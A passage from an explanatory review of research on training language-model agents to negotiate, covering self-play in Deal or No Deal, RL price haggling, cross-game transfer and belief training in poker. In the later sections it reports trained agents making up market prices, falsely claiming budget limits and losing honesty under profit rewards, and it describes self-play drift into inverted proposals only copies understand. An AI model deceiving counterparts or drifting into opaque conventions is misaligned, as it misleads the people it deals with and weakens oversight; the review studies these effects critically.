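LD(π) = E [ KL( P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) ) ]

where x is a prompt, P gives the probabilities of what people would write next, and π gives the model's. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and it is zero if they are identical. E is the average over prompts.

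Sullivan and Koller prove that reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer puts no upper limit on this drift. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of examples does limit it, because the model always moves towards the same text. The proof shows that unlimited drift is possible, not that it will happen.

They also trained three small models on school mathematics. Two of them produced reasoning that was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning. Separate runs of these two models also drifted in different directions, as if each run had settled on its own convention. The third model, which could already do much of the task, hardly drifted. All three models reasoned alone, so these results may not carry over fully to negotiation, where a partner has to understand each message.

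The meaning of agents' language can drift even when the grammar stays intact. In a translation game, *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) found that adding a reward for natural-sounding sentences reduced drift somewhat but did not preserve the sentences' meaning. Tying the words to images as well worked better. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) likewise measures drift in structure and meaning separately.

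### Ten rounds of self-play

Liao and colleagues started from GPT-3.5, a general-purpose OpenAI model that already wrote good English. After each round of self-play, they fine-tuned it on its own dialogues that scored above average, a method called filtered behaviour cloning.

*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) shows why imitating successes can work, in the simple case where the reward R(d) of a dialogue d is either 1 or 0. If the old model π₀ produced the dialogues, the success rate of a new model π is

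J(π) = E₀ [ (π(d) / π₀(d)) × R(d) ]

where E₀ is the average over the old model's dialogues. Since u ≥ 1 + log u for every positive number u,

J(π) ≥ E₀ [ R(d) × (1 + log π(d) − log π₀(d)) ]

Only log π(d) on the right-hand side depends on the new model, so making the successful dialogues more likely raises a lower bound on the success rate. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) adds that leaving out the failures keeps training stable.

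Whether a score counts as a success depends on the average. In the first round of the mixed-motive game (λ = 0), the average score was 0.4, so a single point was above average. The filter therefore mostly separated games that ended in a deal from games that didn't. Once the average is near 6, the filter is more selective, but not always in a useful way. In the worked example, it would keep B's side of the first deal, which scored 10, and discard A's, which scored 5, even though the deal was Pareto-optimal.

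Self-play scores rose from 0.4 to 5.8 in the mixed-motive game, where the highest possible average is 7.5. In the cooperative game (λ = 1), they rose from 0.7 to 12.1, out of a possible 15. GPT-4, a stronger model, scored 4.3 and 8.8 without training on the game.

The researchers then tested the model from every other round with crowd workers, collecting 1,175 dialogues. They paid the workers mostly by the point, because they had found that the 2017 payment scheme encouraged people to finish as quickly as possible.

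With people, the score rose from 0.8 to 4.9 in the mixed-motive game and from 4.6 to 11.6 in the cooperative one. In the cooperative game, the untrained model did much better with people than with a copy of itself because people steered it, for example by suggesting a division. The cooperative score peaked at 11.6 and began to fall before the tenth round.

So the training helped with unfamiliar partners, unlike reinforcement learning in 2017. The models' messages also stayed understandable. Liao and colleagues suggest that ten rounds may be too few for a model to overfit to itself, or that better language models may be more robust. They also suggest that a model trained on text by many different people may behave more like a varied group of partners than a single partner.

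### More deals, but not better ones

The share of games ending in agreement and the share ending in a Pareto-optimal deal both rose sharply. The last column below gives the share of agreements that were Pareto-optimal, calculated by dividing the second share by the first. Each cell gives the figures before training and after ten rounds.

| Game and partner | Agreement | Pareto-optimal, out of all games | Pareto-optimal, out of deals |
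| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixed-motive, with a copy | 6.8% → 96.4% | 2.2% → 46.0% | 32% → 48% |
| Mixed-motive, with people | 13.3% → 76.5% | 8.9% → 49.0% | 67% → 64% |
| Cooperative, with a copy | 6.8% → 91.0% | 5.8% → 89.6% | 85% → 98% |
| Cooperative, with people | 32.7% → 64.0% | 16.3% → 38.0% | 50% → 59% |

In mixed-motive games with people, there were many more deals after training, but they were no better than before. For comparison, pairs of people in the 2017 dataset agreed 80.1% of the time, and 76.9% of their deals were Pareto-optimal.

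The scores tell much the same story. The untrained model averaged 0.4 points in mixed-motive self-play and agreed 6.8% of the time, which comes to about 5.9 points per deal. The trained model averaged 5.8 points and agreed 96.4% of the time, or about 6.0 per deal. (Because the 0.4 is rounded, the first figure could be anywhere from about 5.1 to 6.6.)

Liao and colleagues ran a similar check on the games with people. The correlation between the number of training rounds and the score was 0.29 across all games, but −0.04 across games that ended in a deal. In self-play, the correlation was 0.44 across all games and still 0.34 across those that ended in a deal, so the deals the model made with a copy of itself may have improved a little.

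They conclude that the model learned to follow the rules, make things up less and reach agreement, but not high-level bargaining strategy. Before training, the model broke the rules in 14% of mixed-motive games and 56% of cooperative ones, for example by submitting an impossible proposal. After training, it broke them in fewer than 1%. But rule-breaking can't explain most of the untrained model's failures in mixed-motive games, because about 93% of those games ended without a deal, usually because the two proposals didn't match.

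The model also became more consistent. GPT-4 flagged messages that misstated the player's values, proposed an impossible division or contradicted what the players had agreed. The share of flagged messages fell from 27% to 6% in mixed-motive games and from 24% to 4% in cooperative ones.

Liao and colleagues contrast this with the deception Lewis and colleagues reported. But the check Liao and colleagues used would probably miss a bluff like the one with the books, because asking for an item isn't a false statement about its value.

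Their explanation seems right for the mixed-motive game. In the cooperative game the model may have learned something more, though part of what it learned worked better with a copy of itself than with people. Its dialogues became much longer, and it often told its partner exactly what each item was worth. After training, 98% of its deals with a copy were Pareto-optimal, compared with 59% of its deals with people. People, unlike a copy, sometimes didn't read the long messages to the end, and some deals failed as a result.

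An imitation experiment also suggests that self-play taught mostly basic skills. Liao and colleagues fine-tuned the original GPT-3.5 on 300 of the human dialogues from 2017 in which players had scored points. Without self-play, this model scored 4.8 with people in the mixed-motive game, almost matching the 4.9 reached with up to ten rounds of self-play. Fine-tuning on dialogues written by GPT-4 gave scores of 4.2 in the mixed-motive game and 11.0 in the cooperative one.

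Adding self-play to these fine-tuned models brought smaller gains. In the best of three further rounds for each model, scores rose from 4.8 to 5.7, from 4.2 to 5.8 and from 11.0 to 11.7. However, the second model fell to 3.6 one round after reaching 5.8, and picking the best of three noisy results exaggerates the gain. Self-play may therefore add something to imitation, but it isn't clear how much.

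Nor did the researchers train a version against a fixed opponent, so it isn't clear whether it mattered that the partner was learning too.

### When the model proposed the wrong half

The strictly competitive version (λ = −1) failed outside self-play. The trained models reached agreement with copies of themselves more and more often, but they did not improve against GPT-4 over 100 games per round. About 95% of preliminary games with people ended without agreement.

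The model had learned to submit the other player's items instead of its own. In the worked example, if the players agree that A will take the hat, A should submit "1 hat" and B should submit "2 books and 3 balls". If both players make this mistake, A submits "2 books and 3 balls" and B submits "1 hat". The two lists still add up to the full set of items, so the software records a deal, but each player gets the other's share.

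If A is a person and B is the model, both submit "1 hat". The lists don't add up to the available items, so both players score zero. The inverted proposals are a convention that works only among copies of the model. They are a clear case of drift in meaning, because they look normal but no longer mean what the rules say they mean.

Self-play has its strongest guarantees in zero-sum games, but they apply only if training reaches an equilibrium, and ten rounds of filtered behaviour cloning may not reach one. Either player can also secure zero points by refusing every deal. If both refuse, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so mutual refusal is an equilibrium. A high rate of failed negotiations is therefore not necessarily a sign of bad play in the zero-sum game, but the inverted proposals are, because they prevent deals that both players have accepted.

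Liao and colleagues attribute the problem to a shortage of good examples. They also kept games in which the players agreed but scored zero, because so few games ended with a positive reward. With so few successes to imitate, the model could come to rely mostly on an odd strategy that had happened to work a few times. Two other models, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama-2 70B, succeeded too rarely in early tests to improve even from the first round.

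### Fourteen times better than what?

Liao and colleagues report that self-play scores rose 14-fold in the mixed-motive game and 17-fold in the cooperative one. The increases are this large mainly because GPT-3.5 started so low. Ten other prompts for the mixed-motive game also gave low average scores, between 0.18 and 0.52, so an unlucky prompt doesn't explain the low start. GPT-4 started at 4.3, and the highest possible average is 7.5, so training could have raised its score at most about 1.7-fold.

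When a weak model improves this much, it may only have stopped making a basic mistake. In the mathematics experiment by Sullivan and Koller, about two-thirds of one model's gain came from learning to stop writing after giving its answer. A better test is whether training still helps a model that can already reach deals, and whether it improves the deals themselves. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, warn that the rate of agreement does not distinguish competence from agreeableness.

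*Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) later trained a more capable model, Qwen2.5-7B, on Deal or No Deal with a fixed partner. Training the model to imitate its own successful dialogues no longer helped. It scored 0.52 before and 0.50 after, on a scale that also rewards quick deals, while the paper's reinforcement-learning method reached 0.70.

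## Haggling over prices and contracts

In Deal or No Deal, both players can gain by finding out what the other values. Two people haggling over the price of a single item can't, because every dollar the buyer saves is a dollar the seller loses. They share only an interest in reaching a deal, provided the buyer can pay more than the item costs the seller. In the mixed-motive game, Liao and colleagues' model mostly learned to reach agreement more often. Price haggling makes it easy to check whether a model has also learned to get better terms.

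### A learning buyer and a fixed seller

In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, to buy products listed on Amazon. (This is a different group from the one that built SPIRAL.) The seller was a fixed, untrained copy of the same model.

The buyer has a private budget B and the seller has a private cost C. Each can speak up to six times, and each reply contains some private reasoning, a message and a formal move such as an offer. If they agree on a price P, the buyer's reward is

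R = (B − P) / |B − C|

If the buyer's budget is $50, the seller's cost is $30 and they agree on a price of $35, the buyer scores 15/20 = 0.75, the share of the possible gain that it kept. It would score 1 if it paid only the seller's cost and 0 if it paid its whole budget.

A game without a deal scores 0. If the buyer offers more than its budget or breaks the format rules, the game ends with a score of −1. In some games the seller's cost is higher than the buyer's budget, so the buyer should walk away. The software doesn't let the seller go below its cost, so any deal in these games puts the buyer over budget. The formula then gives −1 or less, and the researchers raise any lower score to −1.

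The researchers trained with GRPO for 60 steps. Each step included eight attempts at each of 64 products, or 512 negotiations. They used 802 products for training and kept another 128 for testing.

### Four phases

At first the buyer opened with offers close to its budget. Its behaviour then changed in four phases:

1. Steps 0 to 12: its opening offers fell quickly, and it almost stopped going over budget.
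2. Steps 12 to 20: its offers were now so low that the seller kept refusing. Conversations dragged on, and fewer games ended in a deal than at any other time in training.
3. Steps 20 to 30: it opened slightly higher, and the deals came back.
4. Steps 30 to 60: its opening offers fell again, but this time about 90% of games still ended in a deal.

GRPO scores attempts against one another, which helps explain the first three phases. When most attempts open near the budget, one that opens low and still gets a deal scores higher than the rest. Once most attempts open very low and fail, those that make some concessions score higher.

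On the test products, facing the same seller as in training, the buyer did much better than before. It also beat GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, set to reason at length:

| Buyer | Reward | Games with a deal | Share of the gain per deal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B, trained | 0.77 | 92% | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 0.01 | 73% | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.40 | 92% | 0.44 |

Here training clearly improved the buyer's deals, not only how often it reached one. About a fifth of the improvement came from following the rules, and most of the rest came from better prices. Multiplying the last two columns gives about 0.18 for the untrained buyer, so penalties must have lowered its score by roughly 0.16 points a game.

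Liu and colleagues also tested the trained buyer against GPT-5.4, a seller it had not faced before. They report a reward of 0.41 for the trained buyer and 0.18 for GPT-5.4 as buyer. The trained buyer closed fewer deals, 75% compared with 91% for GPT-5.4.

The paper gives 0.41 as both the trained buyer's reward and its share of the gain per deal, but these can't both be right if a quarter of the games ended with no deal and no reward. If 0.41 is the share per deal, the trained buyer's reward would be about 0.31, and the same correction would give GPT-5.4 about 0.17. The trained buyer scores higher than GPT-5.4 with or without the correction.

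At least part of what the trained buyer learned works on an unfamiliar seller. Its reward fell by about half, but so did GPT-5.4's, which suggests that the new seller was simply tougher. The trained buyer also closed noticeably fewer deals with the new seller, while GPT-5.4 closed about as many as before. That drop looks more like a habit from training with a seller that gave way.

### Persuasion or a low first offer?

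Liu and colleagues attribute the buyer's results in the last phase of training to "advanced persuasion". Their best argument is that very low opening offers led to deadlock in the second phase but not in the fourth, so something other than the opening offer must have changed. That could be the buyer's wording, but it could also be how fast the buyer raises its offers or when it decides to settle.

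They also suggest that conversations got longer in the fourth phase because the buyer was persuading the seller, but their own breakdown doesn't really support that explanation. In games where a deal was possible, conversations were longest around step 20 and then settled at a shorter length. Conversations stayed long in games where no deal was possible.

In one of their sample dialogues, the buyer's gain looks more like the result of a low opening offer. The product is a cologne that lists for $70 and costs the seller $23.24, and the buyer's budget is $56. The untrained buyer offers $50, then says $56 is its maximum, and the seller accepts $56. The trained buyer opens at $10 and says its budget is tight. The seller replies that it can't go below $30. The buyer tries $25, then offers $30 and claims it can go no higher, and the seller accepts. The trained buyer earned 0.79, mostly because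 the seller revealed in its first reply that it would accept a price close to its cost.

Tests with difficult sellers are stronger evidence that the buyer learned to persuade. The researchers told the seller to beg, insult the buyer or refuse almost every offer. With the stubborn seller, the trained buyer reached a deal in 40% of games, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. A low opening offer alone is unlikely to explain that result. But the stubborn seller was the same Qwen model with an extra instruction, and the buyer had bargained with that model about 30,000 times, so it may have learned which phrases work on Qwen.

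A useful control would be a simple program that opens at a fifth of the list price, raises its offer in small steps and leaves only the wording to an untrained model. Liu and colleagues mention an earlier system in which a program chose the prices, but didn't include it in their comparison.

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) ran nearly the opposite test by taking the words away. They trained Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. In each round, the buyer and seller name a price and send a message at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint.

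When the researchers removed the messages and left only the prices, the trained buyer's advantage fell from 22% of the available gain to 1%. A trained seller still got better prices without messages, but it reached a deal in only 2.5% of its games instead of 63%. The messages seem to matter on both sides, and for the buyer they may matter more than the prices. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a model trained with messages may play badly without them for reasons unrelated to persuasion.

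### What makes a strong haggler

Bold opening offers are also associated with good results in models that had no special training for the experiment. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had five leading models of 2025 play 15,000 price negotiations with one another and with copies of themselves. As a seller, OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs, but it then conceded faster than any of them. When it made a deal, it got 77% of the available gain, the largest share of any seller, and it reached a deal in 96% of its games. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest and got the smallest share of the gain and the fewest deals. The models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that bold openings caused o3's success.

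Knowing the other side's limit helps models less than one would expect. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested five models without further training and told only one side the other's limit. With every model, the side that didn't know got the better price. It usually opened with an offer the other side couldn't accept, then conceded to a price that still favoured it. The informed side made a milder first offer and conceded more. Riemer and colleagues found a similar gap between what models knew and how they played in rock-paper-scissors.

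Reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model bargain harder. Bergemann and colleagues first trained Qwen3 models to imitate DeepSeek-R1's negotiations with itself. This roughly doubled the models' share of the gain, but they closed fewer deals. The researchers then trained them with reinforcement learning against a fixed GPT-4.1, and the models closed more deals again, at worse prices. Before reinforcement learning, the buyer in the Amazon experiment conceded too much, while these models held firm too often. In both cases, reinforcement learning seems to have corrected the habit that most reduced the model's reward.

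### One seller, several buyers

In July 2026 the group behind the Amazon experiment trained a seller to bargain with three fixed copies of the group's trained buyer (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*). The seller could send at most seven messages in total and three to any one buyer, so it had to work out quickly which buyer had the most money. Its reward was the share it captured of the gap between its cost and the list price.

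The seller first learned not to sell at a loss, and then to close deals with whichever buyer was willing. Finally, it learned to hold out for the list price and see which buyer raised their offer towards it. It earned 0.58, compared with 0.12 for GPT-5.1, and made 99.5% of its deals with the richest buyer, compared with 38% for GPT-5.1.

The training market made this strategy unusually effective. Only one of the three buyers could ever afford the list price, so refusing to go lower soon showed which one it was. The researchers then tried five buyers with less predictable budgets and let them choose their own opening offers. The seller's lead over GPT-5.1 shrank to 0.54 against 0.40, and the seller found the richest buyer in 71% of its deals. GPT-5.1 did better than before partly because the richest buyer now usually made the highest opening offer. The new buyers all came from the training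 run that produced the old ones, so this is only a limited test of how the seller handles unfamiliar partners.

### Six games, six specialists

Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, asked whether training on one kind of negotiation helps with another. They built SocialRL, a training system from Microsoft, and used it to train six specialists. Each specialist was a copy of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, trained on a different game.

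Two of the games, Deal or No Deal and CaSiNo, are about dividing things up. In CaSiNo, two campers share out food, water and firewood. Craigslist and Marketplace are about price. In Craigslist, a buyer and a seller haggle over a second-hand item, while in Marketplace the model is always the buyer. In Job Interview, a worker and a recruiter settle five points of a contract, including salary, holiday and workplace. In Calendar, the model arranges a meeting for its user with someone who prefers different times. Marketplace and Calendar come from Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, which tests whether AI agents act in their users' interests.

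Hua and colleagues don't name the opponents that the specialists trained with or the three used in the final tests. Their system can connect a model to other commercial or open models and to scripted programs. Their results therefore can't show whether it matters if the training opponents learn, stay fixed or come from a mixed pool.

In the two price games, the reward is the model's share of the bargaining range, much as in the Amazon experiment but without negative scores. The division and contract games need something else, because the same score can be excellent when the two sides want the same things and poor when they don't. Hua and colleagues therefore compare the model's score z, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a reference score m. In Job Interview, m is what the model would get from the contract that leaves the worse-off side as well off as possible. The reward is

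r = [σ((z − m)/0.2) − σ(−m/0.2)] / [σ((1 − m)/0.2) − σ(−m/0.2)]

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve. If m is 0.6, scores of 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 earn rewards of 0.27, 0.54, 0.82 and 1. The reward rises fastest around the reference contract, but it keeps rising beyond it, so the model still gains by getting more than that contract would give it.

This is how the specialists did on their own games:

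| Game | Base model | Specialist | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deal or No Deal | 0.583 | 0.656 | 0.665 |
| CaSiNo | 0.476 | 0.503 | 0.559 |
| Craigslist | 0.318 | 0.583 | 0.746 |
| Job Interview | 0.479 | 0.594 | 0.590 |
| Calendar | 0.301 | 0.540 | 0.702 |
| Marketplace | 0.174 | 0.838 | 0.985 |
| Average | 0.389 | 0.619 | 0.708 |

On average, the specialists do about as well as GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which are probably far larger. But GPT-5.5, a single general model, beats the specialists in five of the six games.

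Almost half of the average gain comes from Marketplace, where the base model made a basic mistake. Its first offer was on average 96% of the most it could pay, and 62% of its opening messages revealed its limit or budget. After training, it opened at 36% of its limit and almost never revealed that limit.

Training made the model more selective in Calendar. Hua and colleagues found that the Calendar specialist arranged fewer meetings than a model that hadn't trained on that game (74% of games instead of 92%), but it got the user's best possible time more often (38% of games instead of 16%).

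The Craigslist and Marketplace specialists didn't learn only from playing. Reinforcement learning alone failed on Craigslist because the base model opened below its target price in only 3% of games, so it rarely tried anything worth rewarding. Hua and colleagues first trained the model to imitate example negotiations, which raised that share to 71%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 78% and taught the model to concede more slowly.

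### What carries over to other games

Each row below shows how a model trained on one game scores on all six:

| Trained on | Deal or No Deal | CaSiNo | Craigslist | Job Interview | Calendar | Marketplace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 0.583 | 0.476 | 0.318 | 0.479 | 0.301 | 0.174 |
| Deal or No Deal | 0.656 | 0.491 | 0.282 | 0.481 | 0.370 | 0.150 |
| CaSiNo | 0.597 | 0.503 | 0.309 | 0.463 | 0.331 | 0.168 |
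| Craigslist | 0.564 | 0.494 | 0.583 | 0.447 | 0.266 | 0.491 |
| Job Interview | 0.610 | 0.511 | 0.328 | 0.594 | 0.373 | 0.161 |
| Calendar | 0.607 | 0.474 | 0.167 | 0.311 | 0.540 | 0.172 |
| Marketplace | 0.558 | 0.464 | 0.502 | 0.371 | 0.268 | 0.838 |

Training on either price game greatly improves a model's score on the other. Training on Craigslist raises the Marketplace score from 0.174 to 0.491, and training on Marketplace raises the Craigslist score from 0.318 to 0.502. In both games it works better to open low and not reveal your limit, and a model that has learned this in one can use it in the other.

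Training on one game doesn't help with most of the others, as it should if models were learning a general skill of negotiation. Apart from the two price games' effects on each other, training on one game lowers the score on another by 0.013 on average. Training on Calendar cuts the Craigslist score almost in half and the Job Interview score by about a third, and training on Marketplace also lowers the Job Interview score.

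Training on Job Interview comes closest to teaching a general skill. It raises scores on four of the other five games, most on Calendar (0.301 to 0.373). A game with five issues plausibly teaches a model to protect what matters most and give way on the rest. But the gains are small, and the one on Craigslist (0.318 to 0.328) is within the noise.

Even the large gain on Marketplace from training on Craigslist may have little to do with playing with other agents. A model trained only to imitate Craigslist negotiations already scored 0.444 on Marketplace, and reinforcement learning on Craigslist seems to have raised that only to 0.491.

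### Why the order matters

Six specialist models are awkward to use, so Hua and colleagues also trained one model on all six games in turn. Neural networks often lose old skills while learning new ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. If the games all trained the same skill, their order would hardly matter, because each game would reinforce it.

Hua and colleagues used the transfer results to choose the order of the training games. They put Calendar first because training on it can damage bargaining habits, which the model hadn't learned yet. CaSiNo and Deal or No Deal came next, then Craigslist just before Marketplace, because training on Craigslist helps so much with Marketplace. Job Interview came last because training on other games tends to reduce performance on it.

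The resulting model averaged 0.627, slightly better than the six specialists. A random order gave 0.58, and an order designed to be bad gave 0.562. All three runs started from the model that had imitated Craigslist negotiations. The researchers tried only one sequence of each kind, so the exact differences may not replicate. The pattern is, however, consistent with the transfer table.

The most surprising result was on Calendar, where the combined model scored 0.742, far above the Calendar specialist's 0.540. It had trained on Calendar first and never returned to it, yet its Calendar score rose from 0.62 to 0.76 in checks made while it trained on CaSiNo and Deal or No Deal. Training on either game alone had also improved Calendar scores, so what a model learns from them seems to help it choose meeting times. Training on Calendar, however, either lowered scores on the price games or left them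 unchanged.

### A good deal for whom?

In the price games, the buyer's and the seller's rewards add up to 1 whenever they agree on a price within the bargaining range, so an agent can earn more only by closing more deals or by taking more from the other side. One worry is that agents trained this way will take as much as they can from whoever they deal with, including people and weaker programs.

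Hua and colleagues reasonably argue that an agent that bargains for someone owes that person, its principal, a good deal. A shopping assistant that reveals its budget has let its user down, however polite it was. In one Craigslist game, the base model had a target price of $209 for an item listed at $275. It opened at that price and ended up paying the full list price, while the trained model got the item for $190. Microsoft takes a similar view in its benchmark, which scores an agent on both how much value it secures for the user and how it does so.

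This justifies hard bargaining but not lying, and the trained models did both. After imitating examples, the Craigslist buyer referred to market prices or comparable items in 30% of its messages, up from 4%. The game provides no such information, so the buyer made some of these prices up, which Hua and colleagues call a limitation. The Amazon buyer that said it could "go no higher" than $30 had a budget of $56. Many people would accept that as ordinary haggling, but an invented market price is harder to excuse because it misleads the seller about the market, not just about how much the buyer can pay.

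Miceli-Barone and colleagues measured this effect by having GPT-5.2 rate honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful). Training for profit lowered the buyer's honesty by 0.35 points and the seller's by up to 0.72, although deception was not part of the reward. One trained seller pushed the average price above the most its untrained buyer was supposed to pay, so the buyer lost money by trading. This kind of harm can also occur without such training. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, o3 as buyer got GPT-4.1 to sell at a loss in 11.5% of games where no price could suit both sides.

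Training the agents on both sides doesn't necessarily solve the problem. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained one model in both roles by self-play, it didn't settle on a fair split. Prices moved in the seller's favour and more negotiations failed, so the two sides together lost up to 14% of the available gain compared with untrained models. In one version, the seller gained 0.15 and the buyer lost 0.22. These results come from a single small model, and a stronger one might learn how much it loses when a deal fails.

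The reward could also penalize false statements. Miceli-Barone and colleagues cite earlier work on a small bargaining model that did this, using a program to detect the false statements. With this penalty, an agent could still keep its budget private and hold out for a low price.

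## Training a model to predict the other player

The haggling models were rewarded only for the price they negotiated, and nobody checked whether they had worked out what the other side believed or wanted. Such a reward might still teach a model to track its partner's beliefs and goals, because that should help it bargain. But the model might instead learn a simpler tactic that works on almost everyone, such as making a low opening offer. Researchers have therefore also tried training models directly to predict the other player.

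### Right answers about false beliefs

The simplest way to train this skill is to reward a model for correctly answering questions about stories like Sally's. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, did this with five Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using GRPO. Most of the 3,200 training questions came from computer-generated stories in which people move objects between rooms. The hardest training questions were third-order, such as "Where does Anne think Bob thinks Carl thinks the ball is?" The test added a fourth person to the chain.

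Even the smallest model improved from 24% to 86% on these fourth-order questions, while GPT-4o got 46%. But the small models probably didn't learn to track beliefs. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses became 88% shorter while its accuracy on the main test rose from 41% to 79%. Fine-tuning on the correct answers, without any reasoning, worked about as well as reinforcement learning. Lu and colleagues conclude that models may be able to solve these tests without simulating anyone's mental state.

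The larger models kept writing out who had seen what. When GPT-4o-mini was given one 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning with the conclusion removed, its accuracy rose from 31% to more than 58%. So the reasoning contained something useful, even if the test didn't require reasoning.

Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, tested more thoroughly whether the gains carry over to other question sets. They trained seven copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, one on each possible combination of three question sets. On OpenToM, which they kept out of training, the trained models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, compared with 59.2% for the untrained model when told to reason step by step.

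The gains didn't even carry over to new types of questions about the same conversations. Training a model on two-choice questions about false beliefs in FANToM raised its accuracy on them from 27% to 91.5%. But when it had to list the characters who knew a fact or could answer a question, it scored 40.9%, slightly below its 43% before training.

The models trained on the object-moving stories also did best on the questions that should be hardest:

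| Trained on | First-order | Second-order | Third-order | Fourth-order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 65.8% | 48.3% | 29.2% | 34.2% |
| First to third order | 73.3% | 77.5% | 86.7% | 94.2% |
| Fourth order only | 35.0% | 52.5% | 73.3% | 85.8% |

Someone who can work out what Anne thinks Bob thinks Carl thinks Dora thinks should easily work out what Anne thinks. Sarangi and Salam suggest that the models found a pattern in the story template that reveals the answer more reliably in the longer questions.

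The two studies' apparently conflicting results on transfer could be explained by how closely each test resembles the training task. Lu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model improved from 55% to 74% on ToMi, a test it hadn't trained on. Like the training task, ToMi consists of short stories about objects that move while someone is away. OpenToM has longer stories, and some of its questions need a second step, such as working out how full a character thinks a container is.

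These results concern literal theory of mind in small models from 2025. Neither study tested whether the models then treated a partner any differently.

### What a belief is worth in poker

In Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, a player's belief about the other player can change the right move. Each player puts one chip in the pot and gets a jack, queen or king. A player can bet one more chip, and the other must then call, by matching it, or fold and lose the pot. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

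Suppose you hold the queen, so your opponent has the king or the jack with equal probability. You know that this opponent always bets with a king and bets with a jack one time in three. The opponent bets. The probability of a king is now

P(king | bet) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × ⅓) = 0.75

If you call, you win the three chips in the pot a quarter of the time and lose one chip otherwise. Your average gain compared with folding is 0.25 × 3 − 0.75 × 1 = 0 chips, so calling and folding are equally good.

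If the opponent bets with every jack, the probability that they have a king after a bet is only 50%, and calling gains one chip on average. If they never bluff, a bet means they have the king, and calling loses a chip. So the right move depends on the opponent's style, which you have to infer from their play. If you think the opponent is equally likely to always bluff or never bluff, seeing one bet raises the probability that they always bluff from 1/2 to 2/3, because a player who always bluffs bets with either card, while one who never bluffs bets only with the king.

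### Rewarding beliefs that predict

*EpiAgent* (2026) describes a way to train a language model to make this kind of inference and act on it. The researchers used Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, in two games: Kuhn poker over five rounds, with new cards each round, and bargaining over second-hand goods. They secretly gave each player a style through its prompt. The styles were patient, balanced or urgent in bargaining, and balanced, aggressive, conservative or inclined to call too often in poker.

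On each turn, the model first reads the history and writes down which style it thinks the opponent has, how confident it is and a short assessment. In bargaining, it also estimates the opponent's target price and limit. It then chooses its action with these beliefs in its prompt.

A reward for the belief would normally require someone to reveal the opponent's true style. The researchers avoid this by rewarding a belief according to how well it predicts what happens next:

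r = log p(o | h, a, b)

Here o is what the agent observes next, h is the history, a is the agent's action and b is its belief. (The formula leaves out the agent's private information, and the researchers also divide by the length of o.) Suppose the model predicts a bet with probability 0.8 when it believes the opponent is aggressive, and 0.3 when it believes the opponent is conservative. If the opponent then bets, the first belief gets a reward of log 0.8 = −0.22 and the second gets log 0.3 = −1.20. Training makes the first belief more likely in similar situations.

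The model calculates these probabilities itself. This is reasonable in self-play, because the opponent is a copy of the model. It may work less well with a person, whose replies the model can't predict from what it would do itself.

Each stage relies on the other, since good actions depend on good beliefs and the beliefs have to explain the behaviour that the actions provoke. Training therefore alternates between them for about 120 steps. The first ten steps reward the model's beliefs, and the next ten reward its actions with the game's score plus a small bonus for variety.

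They compared the result with three other agents built on the same model. One had only a prompt that told it to reason before acting. Another had the same amount of self-play training but no belief stage. The third wrote down beliefs, but the researchers trained only its actions. The table gives average rewards against the same five opponents:

| Agent | Bargaining, as seller | Poker, moving first |
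| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt only | 0.202 | −0.312 |
| Self-play, no belief stage | 0.248 | 0.040 |
| Self-play, untrained beliefs | 0.204 | 0.031 |
| Self-play, trained beliefs | 0.321 | 0.091 |

At least in poker, the comparison with the prompted agent is weak evidence about theory of mind, because agents that relied on prompts alone broke the rules in 23% to 55% of games when they moved second. After self-play, the rate was below 0.1% with or without beliefs.

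In the other three rows, adding a belief stage without training it made the agent slightly worse, while training it gave the best result in both games. The agents in the last two rows produce the same kind of text before acting, so extra reasoning alone doesn't explain the gain.

The bargaining result looks fairly solid. The poker result is weaker, because the differences are about as large as the variation between runs. It also depended on how often training switched stages. Against the prompted agent, switching every ten steps gave 0.181, but switching every five or fifteen gave about 0.04, which is worse than the 0.109 for the agent with no belief stage. The researchers chose ten partly because of this result, and the prompted agent is also one of the five opponents in the main test.

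### Swapping the belief

In both games, the model identified the opponent's style more often after 60 steps than at the start, and more often still after 120. So the prediction reward improved the model's beliefs, although the reward never used the opponent's true style.

The researchers then changed the beliefs of the finished agent without retraining it. They gave it either a random style or the opponent's true style, and had it play against the prompted agent:

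| Game and role | Random belief | Its own belief | True belief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bargaining, buyer | 0.009 | 0.160 | 0.197 |
| Bargaining, seller | 0.406 | 0.429 | 0.506 |
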